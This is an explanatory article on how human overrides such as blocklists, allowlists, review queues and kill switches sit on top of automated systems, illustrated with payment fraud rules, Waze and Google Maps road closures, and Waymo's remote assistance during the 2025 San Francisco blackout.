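# Manual overrides and blocklists on automated decision systems

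## How manual overrides sit on top of a learned system

A learned system is software whose decisions come from a model fitted to data rather than from rules written by hand. Banks use such systems to decline card payments, e-mail providers to catch spam, and navigation apps to pick a route. The organizations that run them usually add an override layer, which lets people change what the system does without changing the model. This layer consists mostly of simple tools: lists of items to refuse (blocklists), lists of items to leave alone (exemption lists, also called allowlists or whitelists), handwritten rules, queues of cases for a person to review, and kill switches that turn off a rule, a feature or the whole system.

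An override is a human action that replaces or blocks a decision the automated system made or would have made. A single override can cover many decisions. Someone who puts a stolen card number on a blocklist overrides every later approval the model would have given that card, without looking at any of the transactions.

### The path of one decision

In a hypothetical example, a model scores a card payment for fraud using the amount, the country, the device and the card's history. The score is 0.62, on a scale where 1 means certain fraud. The shop declines payments that score above 0.80, so this one passes. The software then checks the shop's lists. The card number is on the blocklist, and the rule to decline blocklisted cards has priority over the threshold, so the decision changes to a decline. If the customer's account is also on an exemption list that ranks above the blocklist, the payment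 goes through after all. The software carries out the final decision and logs the score, the deciding rule and the action taken.

The score stayed at 0.62, so only the ranking of the lists determined the outcome. A shop that logs only the final action cannot work out later how often its lists overrode its model.

The payment company Stripe scores payments for fraud risk from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those it rates as high risk, at 75 or above, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Merchants can add their own rules. Stripe's *Rules reference* explains that the software checks "allow" rules first, then "block" rules, then "review" rules, and stops at the first match. In its worked example, a shop allows all payments under $10, whatever their risk, and American payments of normal risk, but blocks payments over $1,000. An American payment of $1,500 with normal risk succeeds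 because the software stops at the allow rule before it reaches the block rule.

Products differ in which list takes priority. Lakera's *Allow and Deny Lists*, the manual for a filter that screens the text going into and out of AI models, puts the allow list first. In Microsoft's e-mail filter, a block entry overrides an allow entry. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask" (which prompts the user), then "allow", so a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broad prohibition. The software company Docker uses the same three lists for its agents but checks "allow" before "ask", so a command on both lists runs without a prompt in Docker's product but triggers one in Claude Code. MaxMind's *How to prioritize custom rules* leaves the order to the customer. In its example, one rule sends payments from risky internet addresses to review and another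 approves everything from a trusted partner. If a payment fits both, the rule the customer put first applies.

Giving exemptions precedence over blocks protects against false positives, where the system acts against something harmless, while giving blocks precedence protects against false negatives, where it lets something harmful pass. Neither order is correct in general, but people who edit a list can't reliably predict the result without knowing which order the system uses.

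### Why people patch instead of retraining

When a model makes a wrong decision, engineers often write a rule instead of retraining the model, that is, fitting it again on new or corrected data. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022 for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. One engineer's model kept misidentifying the president of Egypt, whose name has many spellings. Retraining would have meant going through all the training data and relabelling it, so the engineer added a simple rule that compares strings of letters.

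Labels, the correct answers a model learns from, also arrive late. Another engineer told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on live predictions took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. Retraining schedules in the sample ranged from hourly to every few months, and none of the engineers reported a scientific way to choose one. New versions then had to pass testing, often in several stages, before they reached every customer.

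Even a finished retraining may disappoint. The new model can be better on average and still get wrong what the old one got right, which engineers call a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong:

NFR = Pr(new model wrong | old model right)

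Suppose an old model answers 9,000 of 10,000 test cases correctly. Its successor fixes 500 of the old errors but gets 300 of the previously correct cases wrong, for a total of 9,200. Accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent, and the negative flip rate is 300 / 9,000, or 3.3 percent. The customers behind those 300 cases now get wrong answers, even though the average has improved. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that even confident, correct predictions can flip, and that the risk is greatest when an update adds new categories.

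Model editing is a technique meant to change a single answer inside a language model and leave the rest alone. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual tests of four such methods with more realistic ones. On one set of questions, the methods scored 0.95 to 1.00 in the usual tests and 0.29 to 0.74 in the more realistic ones. A blocklist entry is crude, but it does what its author wanted whenever the input matches exactly.

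Many organizations also don't train their own models, so they can't fix errors through training. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 70 percent of AI agents in use (AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) relied on instructions to an off-the-shelf model without adjusting its internal weights. Makers of language models also need ways to fix problems between releases. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) proposed shipping safety fixes as a short learned prefix that the vendor places before every input. For one model, the prefix increased the number of parameters by 0.003 percent.

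### A formal version: user rules over a model's predictions

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a careful way to patch a learned model. In its example, a lender has been approving applicants over 30 with an income above 50,000 and a master's degree, then lowers the age limit to 26. A model fitted to the old decisions may keep rejecting 28-year-old applicants, and retraining it would require relabelling old applications or waiting for new ones.

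Their system adds an explainer, a program that restates the model's decisions as if-then rules. A user edits a rule, in this example changing "age > 30" to "age > 26". The system stores the edit with instructions for altering applications that fall between the two limits. If the model rejects a 28-year-old, who meets the edited rule, the system changes the age to 31 and runs the same model again. If the model now approves, age was the obstacle, and the lender approves the application. If the model still rejects, something else in the application is the obstacle. A simple filter applied to the model's output could not distinguish these two cases.

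In the second situation, the designer has to choose between a soft and a hard constraint. Under a soft constraint, the model's answer to the altered application stands, so the applicant is rejected. Under a hard constraint, the user's rule applies whatever the model's answer. Daly and colleagues intended hard constraints for matters such as regulatory compliance.

They ran three experiments on four public datasets (tic-tac-toe positions, bank marketing, breast cancer and banknotes), each with 50 repetitions. A program simulated the user and took its corrections from rules fitted to the complete dataset, so it was better informed than most users. In the first experiment, soft patches improved accuracy between retrainings and mostly beat hard patches, except on tic-tac-toe, which rules can describe completely. In the second, the patched model was frozen after a fifth of the data while a second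 model kept retraining. The second model pulled ahead at its first retraining on tic-tac-toe, but the frozen model lost little on banknotes. In the third, the patched model had seen only 2 percent of the data. With soft patches it soon fell behind a model that retrained on freshly labelled cases, but with hard patches it quickly overtook that model.

Soft patches suit small corrections to a model that is already decent. When the model has learned too little, the rules have to determine the decisions themselves. The experiments also assumed that no two user rules conflict, which will not stay true for long on a list with many editors.

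### Measuring an override layer

Four measures make override layers comparable across fields as different as road maps and card fraud: how often people override the system, how fast an override takes effect, how much volume people can handle, and how entries go out of date.

Frequency causes the most confusion, because two different percentages go by similar names. The override rate is the share of all automated decisions that people change. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses. Here are two invented platforms on which review is the only form of override:

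| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Decisions reviewed | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Decisions reversed | 600 | 3,000 |
| Overturn rate | 30% | 3% |
| Override rate | 0.06% | 0.3% |

A's overturn rate is ten times B's, but people change five times as many decisions at B. Neither measure gives the model's error rate, because reviewers mostly see cases that a rule or a complaint picked out, and nobody checks the rest. Companies publish whichever figure they happen to collect. The "refund rate" in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, for instance, is the percentage of reviews that end in a refund, which makes it a kind of overturn rate.

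Latency is the time between when an override is needed and when it takes effect. Published figures tend to cover only the last part of this time. Microsoft promises that a new entry in its e-mail lists will work within five minutes of an administrator saving it, but the administrator may have taken days to notice the problem. An override can also come too late for the case that prompted it. When a merchant adds a wrongly blocked customer to the exemption list, Stripe lets later payments through but does not retry the one it blocked.

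If a system sends 500 cases an hour to 20 reviewers who each finish 20 an hour, the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 800 cases are waiting, which would take the whole team two hours to clear even if no new ones arrived. Too little review capacity therefore causes delays, usually at the worst time, because whatever floods the queue also makes its cases urgent.

### What happens while a case waits

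Every review queue needs a default for what the system does with a case until a person decides. It can let the case through, block it, or stop. Stripe's *Review payments* describes a queue in which most payments have already gone through when a reviewer sees them, and the remedy is a refund. Jobber, whose software handles payments for its business customers, holds a suspicious payment as "pending" until someone has reviewed it, which usually takes one or two business days. An AI agent that asks permission to run a command stops work on that step until the user answers.

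The default action for cases awaiting review determines who is harmed by a slow queue. A backlog means more undetected fraud if the system lets cases through, and makes honest customers wait for their money if it holds them. A platform can have excellent reviewers and still do most of its harm through the default, because most cases spend longer in the queue than under review.

### One decision, a class of decisions, or the whole system

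Overrides also differ in how many decisions they affect. A reviewer at a shop that uses Stripe can refund a payment, which changes only that payment. The "Refund and report fraud" button also adds the card and e-mail address to the shop's blocklists, according to Stripe, so the reviewer's decision applies to every later payment from that customer. Similarly, the permission prompt in Anthropic's Claude Code lets the user approve a command once or turn off future prompts for any command that begins the same way.

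Applying an override more widely saves work but also spreads mistakes. Microsoft extends an allow entry for a wrongly blocked web address to variations of that address. The administrator doesn't have to report each one, but the entry also allows pages that nobody has examined.

The broadest overrides act on the whole system. A kill switch is the most drastic. Several of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept a less drastic option, an older or simpler model they could revert to when the current one failed.

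### Stale entries and the question of permanence

A stale entry is a list entry or rule that was right when someone made it and no longer is. The usual remedy is an expiry, a date or condition at which the override lapses unless someone renews it. Many of Microsoft's block entries lapse after 30 days by default. An allow entry can instead expire after the filter has learned to reach the same verdict without it. *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries* (Khan, 2024) gives an example in which an administrator allows a sender on July 1. The filter continues to rate the sender as malicious until July 29 and rates it as clean from July 30. The software removes the entry on September 12, 45 days after the entry last overrode the filter's rating.

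Expiry can also remove an entry that people still need. Microsoft acknowledged that allow entries used to lapse, typically after 30 days, and that the filter then went back to blocking the same legitimate mail. In *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, a 2025 thread on Microsoft's help forum, an administrator still complains of re-entering the same permission for a document-signing service every 45 days.

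The choice of expiry reflects a disagreement about what such lists are for. Lakera recommends them as a temporary measure. Customers report the misclassified text, the company updates its models, and the customers can then delete their entries. Daly and colleagues likewise suggest moving a user's rule into the training process once training has caught up. By contrast, *Combining rule engines and machine learning*, an essay by a practitioner at the British bank Monzo, calls it "fantastically rare" for a system that began with rules to end up with machine learning alone. It advises against trying to make a model replicate what rules already do well.

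A stopgap can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that old filters stayed in place after the model had improved because removing them might cause unpredictable failures. Some rules serve purposes other than correcting a model. When Covid began, another engineer's company hard-coded a reserve of computing resources for hospitals. Some laws also require that a person be able to override an automated decision, however accurate the model becomes.

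## Road closures entered by hand in Waze and Google Maps

A road closure in a navigation app works like a blocklist entry for a stretch of road. Google owns both Google Maps and Waze, and both apps choose routes largely by estimating how long each road will take to drive, based on the movements of their users' phones. A flood or a crash can make these estimates useless within minutes, so both apps also accept closures from people. Waze relies on people more openly than Google Maps does, with drivers reporting what they see, volunteers editing the map, and public agencies submitting closures. Most of the public documentation concerns Waze.

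### What a closure does to a route

Waze stores roads as short segments. Suppose it finds three routes across a town: a side street that takes 9 minutes, a main road that takes 12 and a ring road that takes 15. It proposes the side street. If an editor closes one segment of that street, Waze stops sending traffic over that segment and proposes the main road. The 9-minute estimate stays the same, as the fraud score of 0.62 did in the card example, but it no longer affects the outcome. According to Wazeopedia, the handbook that Waze's volunteers write, these closures preserve the road's traffic data, so the software still has estimates to use when the road reopens.

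Waze editors can close a road in one direction or both, but not a single lane, and Waze treats any delay from a closed lane as an ordinary traffic jam. Closing several consecutive segments also closes the junctions between them, but not the ones at either end. Editors enter recurring restrictions, such as a street that shuts every weekday while schoolchildren play there, in a separate scheduling system.

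### Who can close a road, and how long it takes

| Channel | Who uses it | Time until the closure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Report in the app | Any driver near the road | At once for the driver who reports it; for others, usually after more reports |
| Waze Map Editor | Volunteer editors and approved agencies | 1 to 4 minutes |
| Data feed | Partner agencies | 1 to 4 minutes |
| E-mail | Agencies | Up to two business days |

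The times for the last three channels come from Waze. Drivers have the least power. A guide for Waze's volunteers limits drivers' reports to roads within about 100 metres, in the direction they are travelling. According to the guide, a closure reported on a quiet street appears immediately and lasts 30 minutes unless another driver confirms it. Waze's help page *Report road closures* describes a stricter rule, under which a report changes the reporter's route immediately but reaches the map only when more drivers report the same thing. In parts of the United States, a chat program helps volunteer editors handle these reports. Wazeopedia's page *Waze Closures Bot* tells editors to research each reported closure before they activate it.

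Agencies that often close roads can publish a data feed, a file listing the coordinates, direction and times of each closure. Waze fetches the file every few minutes, according to Waze's *Constructing a partner feed*. In 2026 Esri, whose mapping software many local governments use, let its customers send closures directly from that software to both Google Maps and Waze. Mitchell reports in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze* that more than 100 communities already contribute closures through Esri's program.

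An agency without a feed can e-mail a spreadsheet, a screenshot or a marked-up map. Someone presumably has to enter these by hand, which would explain the delay of two business days. A closure e-mailed on a Friday evening could therefore be missing from the map until Tuesday, which is fine for a parade planned weeks ahead but too late for a flood.

Data feeds add closures to the Waze map quickly and automatically only when the data is complete. If a feed leaves out required information, the closure goes to volunteer editors as a "map problem" for them to approve or reject, according to Waze's *Road closure information*. Until they approve it, the closure does not appear on the map, and drivers continue to get routes over the closed road.

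Closures can also conflict. In an example from Waze, a volunteer closes a segment from 9:00 to 10:00, and an agency's feed closes the same segment from 9:30 to 9:45. The agency's closure takes priority at 9:30, then the volunteer's resumes at 9:45 and runs until 10:00. If the software had discarded the volunteer's closure, the road would have reopened 15 minutes too soon.

### How a closed road reopens

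Waze says it marks a closed road as open again when the end time passes, when the agency reports through its feed or by e-mail that it has reopened the road early, or when Waze's software detects "significant levels of driving" on the road.

People are responsible for both setting a closure's end time and reporting that it has ended early. Whoever enters the closure has to choose in advance when the override will expire, often without knowing how long the work or the flood will last. The maximum period is 183 days, according to an undated Wazeopedia draft. If an agency finishes early and forgets to tell Waze, the closure becomes a stale entry.

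In the third case the automated system overrides the human. Waze's *Mastering the "Turn Off Traffic Detection" in the WME* (WME is the Waze Map Editor) describes how the software suspends a closure when a significant number of vehicles enter the segment within a short time, then restores it when the traffic dies away. The check runs about every 10 minutes, according to a guide for Waze's volunteers. The suspension is meant to limit the damage from mistakes. If someone closes an open road by accident, through traffic should lift the closure within a few minutes, according to Wazeopedia.

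That protection depends on drivers who ignore the app or don't use it, because Waze stops sending anyone down a road marked closed. A busy motorway has plenty of such drivers. On a lane that sees three cars an hour, an accidental closure may stay until its end time because the software has too little traffic data to detect the mistake. Cars on a closed road also show only that it is passable. The drivers could be residents whom the police have let past a roadblock, or people leaving a danger zone.

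Satellite positioning errors can also lead the software to reopen a road that is still shut, because phones in an open lane can appear to be in a closed lane right beside it. Editors can prevent this by ticking "HOV/Service Road adjacent" (HOV lanes are reserved for cars with several occupants). Waze then ignores all live traffic on the segment, according to its *Inform drivers of large-scale unplanned disruptions*, which advises using the option only in this situation. Ticking the box makes the closure a hard constraint in the sense of Daly and colleagues, whereas without it the closure lasts only until traffic data indicates that the road is open. It also means that live traffic data can no longer correct a mistaken closure.

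The software can also close a road without any human report, when traffic disappears from a segment that normally has some. A volunteer editor may delete such a closure, which then stops affecting routes, but Waze warns that the software creates another if it still detects no traffic within a few minutes. An editor who knows that the road is open but quiet could end up deleting the closure repeatedly. Waze can also use traffic data to reopen a road that someone closed.

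### Evacuation zones

A closure covers particular road segments, but during a fire or hurricane the authorities may want to keep people out of a whole area, including roads that are still physically open. Waze has a separate tool for this, the evacuation zone. An official body sends Waze the zone's outline as a list of coordinates, and later activates it by emailing the zone's name with start and end times.

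The zone's effect depends on when Waze received the outline. If the outline arrived before the crisis, Waze by default routes drivers around the area, even when the detour takes longer, and lets anyone whose destination is inside change it. If it arrives during the crisis, Waze still warns drivers whose destination is inside, but may route others through the zone until the map is updated.

A zone is also weaker than a closure, because drivers can still choose the faster route through it from the list of alternatives unless the roads themselves are closed. Waze says emergency crews can keep navigating inside a zone this way. The company describes the advance version as a pilot in New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach, a list that does not include California.

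### The Los Angeles fires of December 2017

On Wednesday, December 6, 2017, the Skirball Fire shut Interstate 405 where it runs through the hills of Los Angeles. Some drivers looking for a way around it got directions into neighbourhoods that were burning or under evacuation orders. *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), from the local radio station KPCC, offers an explanation: nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone, so they could have routed drivers onto streets that were empty because of the fire. The apps may even have estimated the driving times on those streets correctly.

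That Wednesday morning, a reporter asked Waze for a route to the Getty Center, a museum beside the closed highway. The app suggested the back streets of Bel Air, according to USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017). A police officer at the turn-off was stopping drivers because the road led into the fire, but the closure was not yet in the app. Another user complained on Twitter that Waze would not accept a report that the 405 was shut, because the user was not in the area. The distance limit is presumably meant to prevent pranks and guesses, but here it also blocked a correct report.

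The Los Angeles police warned people against using navigation apps to get around the wildfires, but soon softened the warning. An officer quoted in CNET's *California wildfires* (2017) said the police weren't telling anyone to stop using the apps, only to use them "with caution anywhere near the fires".

A Waze spokesperson told USA Today that on any given day the app would have shown such neighbourhoods as off limits within an hour or two. Waze now gives a time of one to four minutes for a closure in the map editor, which is much shorter mainly because it covers only the last step. The city's transportation department told KPCC that a closure passed through several checks, starting with officers in the field, before anyone reported it to Waze. These checks guard against false closures, which also do harm, but a fire can cross a road while they are under way.

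Waze said on Thursday that about 110 road segments in the area were closed. By Friday afternoon the figure was about 443, according to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017). Waze was working from information supplied by the city. People could therefore enter hundreds of closures within days, but the figures don't show how many dangerous segments were still open in the app at either time. The fourfold increase could reflect the spread of the fires as much as Waze catching up on existing closures. Waze told Inverse that "the process worked as efficiently as it could", but this can't be checked from the press accounts, which don't give the times when the police closed each road and when the closure appeared in the app.

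Google told CNET that it used "algorithmic and manual methods" to account for road closures. The city's transportation department didn't work directly with Google Maps, but Google Maps took some alerts from Waze.

The fires also revived an older dispute. Residents along the 405 had complained for years that Waze filled their narrow canyon roads with traffic that got in the way of emergency vehicles even on normal days. A city councilman, Paul Krekorian, had tried and failed to get Waze to remove some small streets in the area from its routes, according to KPCC. The city could have a road marked closed in the app while it was actually closed, but it could not make Waze stop sending drivers down streets that were legally open.

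### The bridge in Hickory

The corrections in Los Angeles came late, and a family in Hickory, North Carolina, alleges that Google received a correction that had no effect for two years.

Philip Paxson, a medical device salesman, drowned on September 30, 2022, when his car went off a collapsed bridge and fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek. He was driving home at night, in the rain, from his daughter's ninth birthday party, through a neighbourhood he didn't know well. The bridge had collapsed in 2013 and nobody had repaired it. In September 2023, his widow sued Google and several private companies that she says are responsible for the bridge and the land around it.

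The family alleges that Google Maps directed Paxson over the bridge and that several people had told Google about the collapse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google sued after man drove off collapsed bridge while following map directions*, the family's evidence includes e-mail records from a Hickory resident who used the "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that the app was sending drivers across. Google e-mailed her in November 2020 to confirm that it had received a report from her and was reviewing it. The family claims that Google did nothing more. It also alleges that its lawyers sent another correction in October 2022, after Paxson's death, and that Google Maps still showed a route over the bridge on April 6, 2023.

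The Los Angeles Times reported that Google's spokesperson expressed sympathy for the family and said the company aimed to give drivers correct directions and was reviewing the suit. No news outlet appears to have reported a judgment or settlement.

If the family's account is right, the failure was in a review queue that left the road open by default. That default is reasonable for most suggestions, since many edits concern shop hours or street names and a prankster could otherwise close any road in the country, but it is dangerous when a bridge is missing. Paxson died just over two years after the resident's first report, and the suggestion had not changed the route in that time. A queue could treat such reports differently, for example by showing a warning while a reviewer checks them, without letting every user close roads.

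An agency data feed would probably not have helped, because agencies report closures on the roads they maintain. The State Patrol said that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge and that the original developer's company had dissolved, the Los Angeles Times reported. State troopers also found no barriers or warning signs at the site, so it lacked the kind of physical override that had stopped drivers at Bellagio Road. Several parties may well share responsibility, which is one of the questions the lawsuit raises.

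The family also alleges that Google failed to use its traffic data to notice that no driver had crossed the bridge since 2013. Waze uses the same signal, an absence of traffic, when it closes a road automatically. On a quiet residential street, a few minutes without traffic is weak evidence of a closure, but nine years would be hard to explain if the road were passable. Only Google could show whether its data for this bridge was that clear.

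### Roads shown as closed that were open

The opposite error, showing open roads as closed, has become more noticeable since 2025. On May 29 of that year, at the start of the Ascension Day holiday, Google Maps falsely showed closures on motorways across Germany, many of them near large cities such as Berlin, Düsseldorf and Dortmund. According to The Guardian, drivers left the motorways for smaller roads and caused jams there, while the police and road authorities had to answer many questions. The false closures lasted a few hours and were gone by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025).

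Google said that its map information came from outside providers, public sources and users, and that it was reviewing the problem internally, but it did not give a cause. Government Technology's *Why did Google Maps falsely say most of the German autobahns* answered, "No one knows." A person may have entered the closures, but a faulty feed, a detection error or a software bug would look the same to a driver. The Guardian found that Waze and Apple Maps showed traffic mostly flowing freely on the same roads. This makes it slightly less likely that a German agency sent false closures to both Google Maps and Waze, because Waze should then have shown them too, at least until its traffic check removed them.

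On March 10, 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3 near Wiesbaden as closed for more than half a day. Large numbers of drivers left the motorway, and the disruption to city streets was worst at rush hour, according to the City of Wiesbaden's press release *False Report Circulated for Hours*. Andreas Kowol, who heads the city's transportation department, called Google's response time "excessively long" and demanded that such corrections happen "within minutes, not hours". The city did not say what caused the error.

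Kowol's standard is roughly what Waze's volunteers expect of their own app, which should lift a mistaken closure within minutes if cars keep driving through. The A3 is one of Germany's most important motorways, so some drivers probably stayed on it whatever the app showed. If Google Maps has a similar check, it did not work that day.

Italy has had at least two such cases on the Brenner motorway, the A22. In one, Google Maps directed drivers between Bolzano and Trento to leave the motorway at Egna, although the motorway's operator confirmed that it was open. 9colonne's *phantom closure on the brenner highway yet another google maps error* notes that roadworks were narrowing the carriageway at the time. The narrowing may have been wrongly recorded as a closure, though the operator's statement does not establish this.

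In September 2026 the same thing happened in Scotland. Google Maps showed the A9, a main road to the north, as closed and sent drivers onto a single-lane country road through the Perthshire villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig. Drivers met oncoming traffic, and some had to reverse to get out (deCourville, 2026, *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*). Residents could not leave their homes, and the disruption lasted a whole weekend (Loupia, 2026, *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*). Google said it had fixed the problem, but users were still reporting trouble days later.

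A false closure can be dangerous even though, unlike a missing one, it doesn't send drivers onto an impassable road. It diverts traffic onto other roads, and an app with many users can send a motorway's traffic down a lane within an hour. deCourville reports that drivers sped along one such narrow road and put residents in danger.

Automatic expiry has also failed. Drivers can report crashes, objects on the road and other hazards in Google Maps, and a report normally disappears if nobody confirms it. In October 2026, these reports stayed on the map for hours or even days in Chicago and several other places in the American Midwest, according to *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026). Because they were hazard reports rather than closures, they did not necessarily change anyone's route. McNeal suspected a fault on Google's servers. Each report may have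 been accurate when a driver made it, but the map filled with stale entries because automatic removal had stopped working.

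## Remote assistance for robotaxis and the San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. When its software can't determine what to do, the car can send a question to a person in a distant office, a process the industry calls remote assistance. The question joins a review queue, as a suspicious payment does, but the car may be stopped in traffic until someone answers. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a surge of these questions from cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The staff fell behind, and some cars waited for a reply at intersections where the traffic lights were out.

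### What a remote assistant does

Waymo's software treats a junction where the traffic lights have gone out as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If its confidence is low, it sends a request for confirmation. A remote assistant with the right certification answers, the car drives on, and the assistant takes the next request, which may come from another city. Assistants don't watch the cars between requests, according to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is empty or dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

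The car can reject the assistant's advice, which makes that advice a soft constraint in the sense of Daly and colleagues. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride across it. But the car doesn't always reject bad advice. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from an assistant. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors, but it presumably has more trouble checking the answer to a question it sent because the sensors left it unsure.

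In remote driving, by contrast, a person controls the car's movement from a distance. Tesla told Markey that it allows this as a last resort. Its operators can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used it only in training.

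Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the industry makes too much of the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argued that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the question is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. The school bus case supports his view, since the assistant never operated the controls.

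An operator can also command the whole fleet by suspending bookings and directing every car in an area to park or return to its depot. This is close to a kill switch, except that a car on the road must first drive to a safe place to stop.

### Staff, cars and response times

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, roughly half in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they supported a fleet of about 3,000 cars, which works out to about 43 cars per assistant. The number of cars on the road per assistant would be lower, because some of the fleet is always charging or parked.

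Waymo's figures also give a rough upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the company provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week. That is at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time per trip, including idle time, so on an ordinary day the cars mostly drive without help.

Waymo would not tell Markey how often its cars ask for help or how often the answer changes what a car does, calling this confidential business information. It said only that the number of requests per mile had fallen and that in the "vast majority" of cases the software resolves its question before anyone replies. All seven companies Markey asked withheld the frequency, so neither an override rate nor an overturn rate can be calculated for any of them.

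Waymo said that a car gets its answer on average in "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant takes to look at the scene. Markey had also asked for worst-case times, but Waymo gave none. Waymo reported a one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Markey's office criticised the longer delay, but for a car waiting its turn at a junction, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than the number of requests ahead of it in the queue.

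### The evening of December 20

The blackout began with a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation and cut power to nearly a third of the city. Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that oversees robotaxi services, describe what followed. Waymo's filing of January 30, 2026 covers the fleet, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) covers the city's side, including the fire department and the 911 line. The outage's start time comes from PG&E, as reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025).

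| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The outage begins; it peaks about two hours later | Smart Cities Dive |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level | Waymo |
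| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo to have that car moved | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue, near a second fire; at 5:53 they are still on hold | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance | Waymo, SFMTA |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

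An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The 911 centre could hardly spare the staff, because it was handling about 40 percent more calls than on an average day. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself.

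That hotline is also an override channel, because a call can get a particular car moved. It failed at the same time as the assistance queue. Waymo told a city hearing on March 2, 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to first responders, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The hotline had also failed on June 8, 2025, when there was no blackout. Dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

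At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., the city had also sent robotaxi companies "avoid the area" messages about the second fire, but a Waymo still blocked a fire crew on its way there. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at the hearing, the emergency management and fire departments recommended building these messages into Waymo's software. The recommendation suggests that someone at Waymo still had to act on the messages by hand, as with a road closure e-mailed to Waze.

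Waymo's cars were still on the streets after the suspension at 5:55. The company let passengers finish their trips, and the cars then had to cross the same dark junctions to reach a parking place or a depot. That probably explains why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

### How many cars got stuck

At a hearing on January 9, Waymo cited trade secrets in refusing to tell the state commission how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed the figures voluntarily. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a stoppage, in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help.

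Some later accounts, including those of SFCTA and KQED, reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. It also includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. The number of cars that waited at a junction because nobody had answered their requests for assistance remains unknown.

In over 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, possibly after a remote assistant had replied, and people had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car. Waymo has not released how long the stops lasted, which matters more to an ambulance crew than how many there were.

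The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several cars, and in seven a Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle. One of these vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true numbers were much higher, because its staff prioritized keeping services running over filing reports.

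Waymo's cars handled most dark signals well. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the following week, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But even a small share of failures can block a city if each one leaves a car in the middle of a junction.

### The arithmetic of the queue

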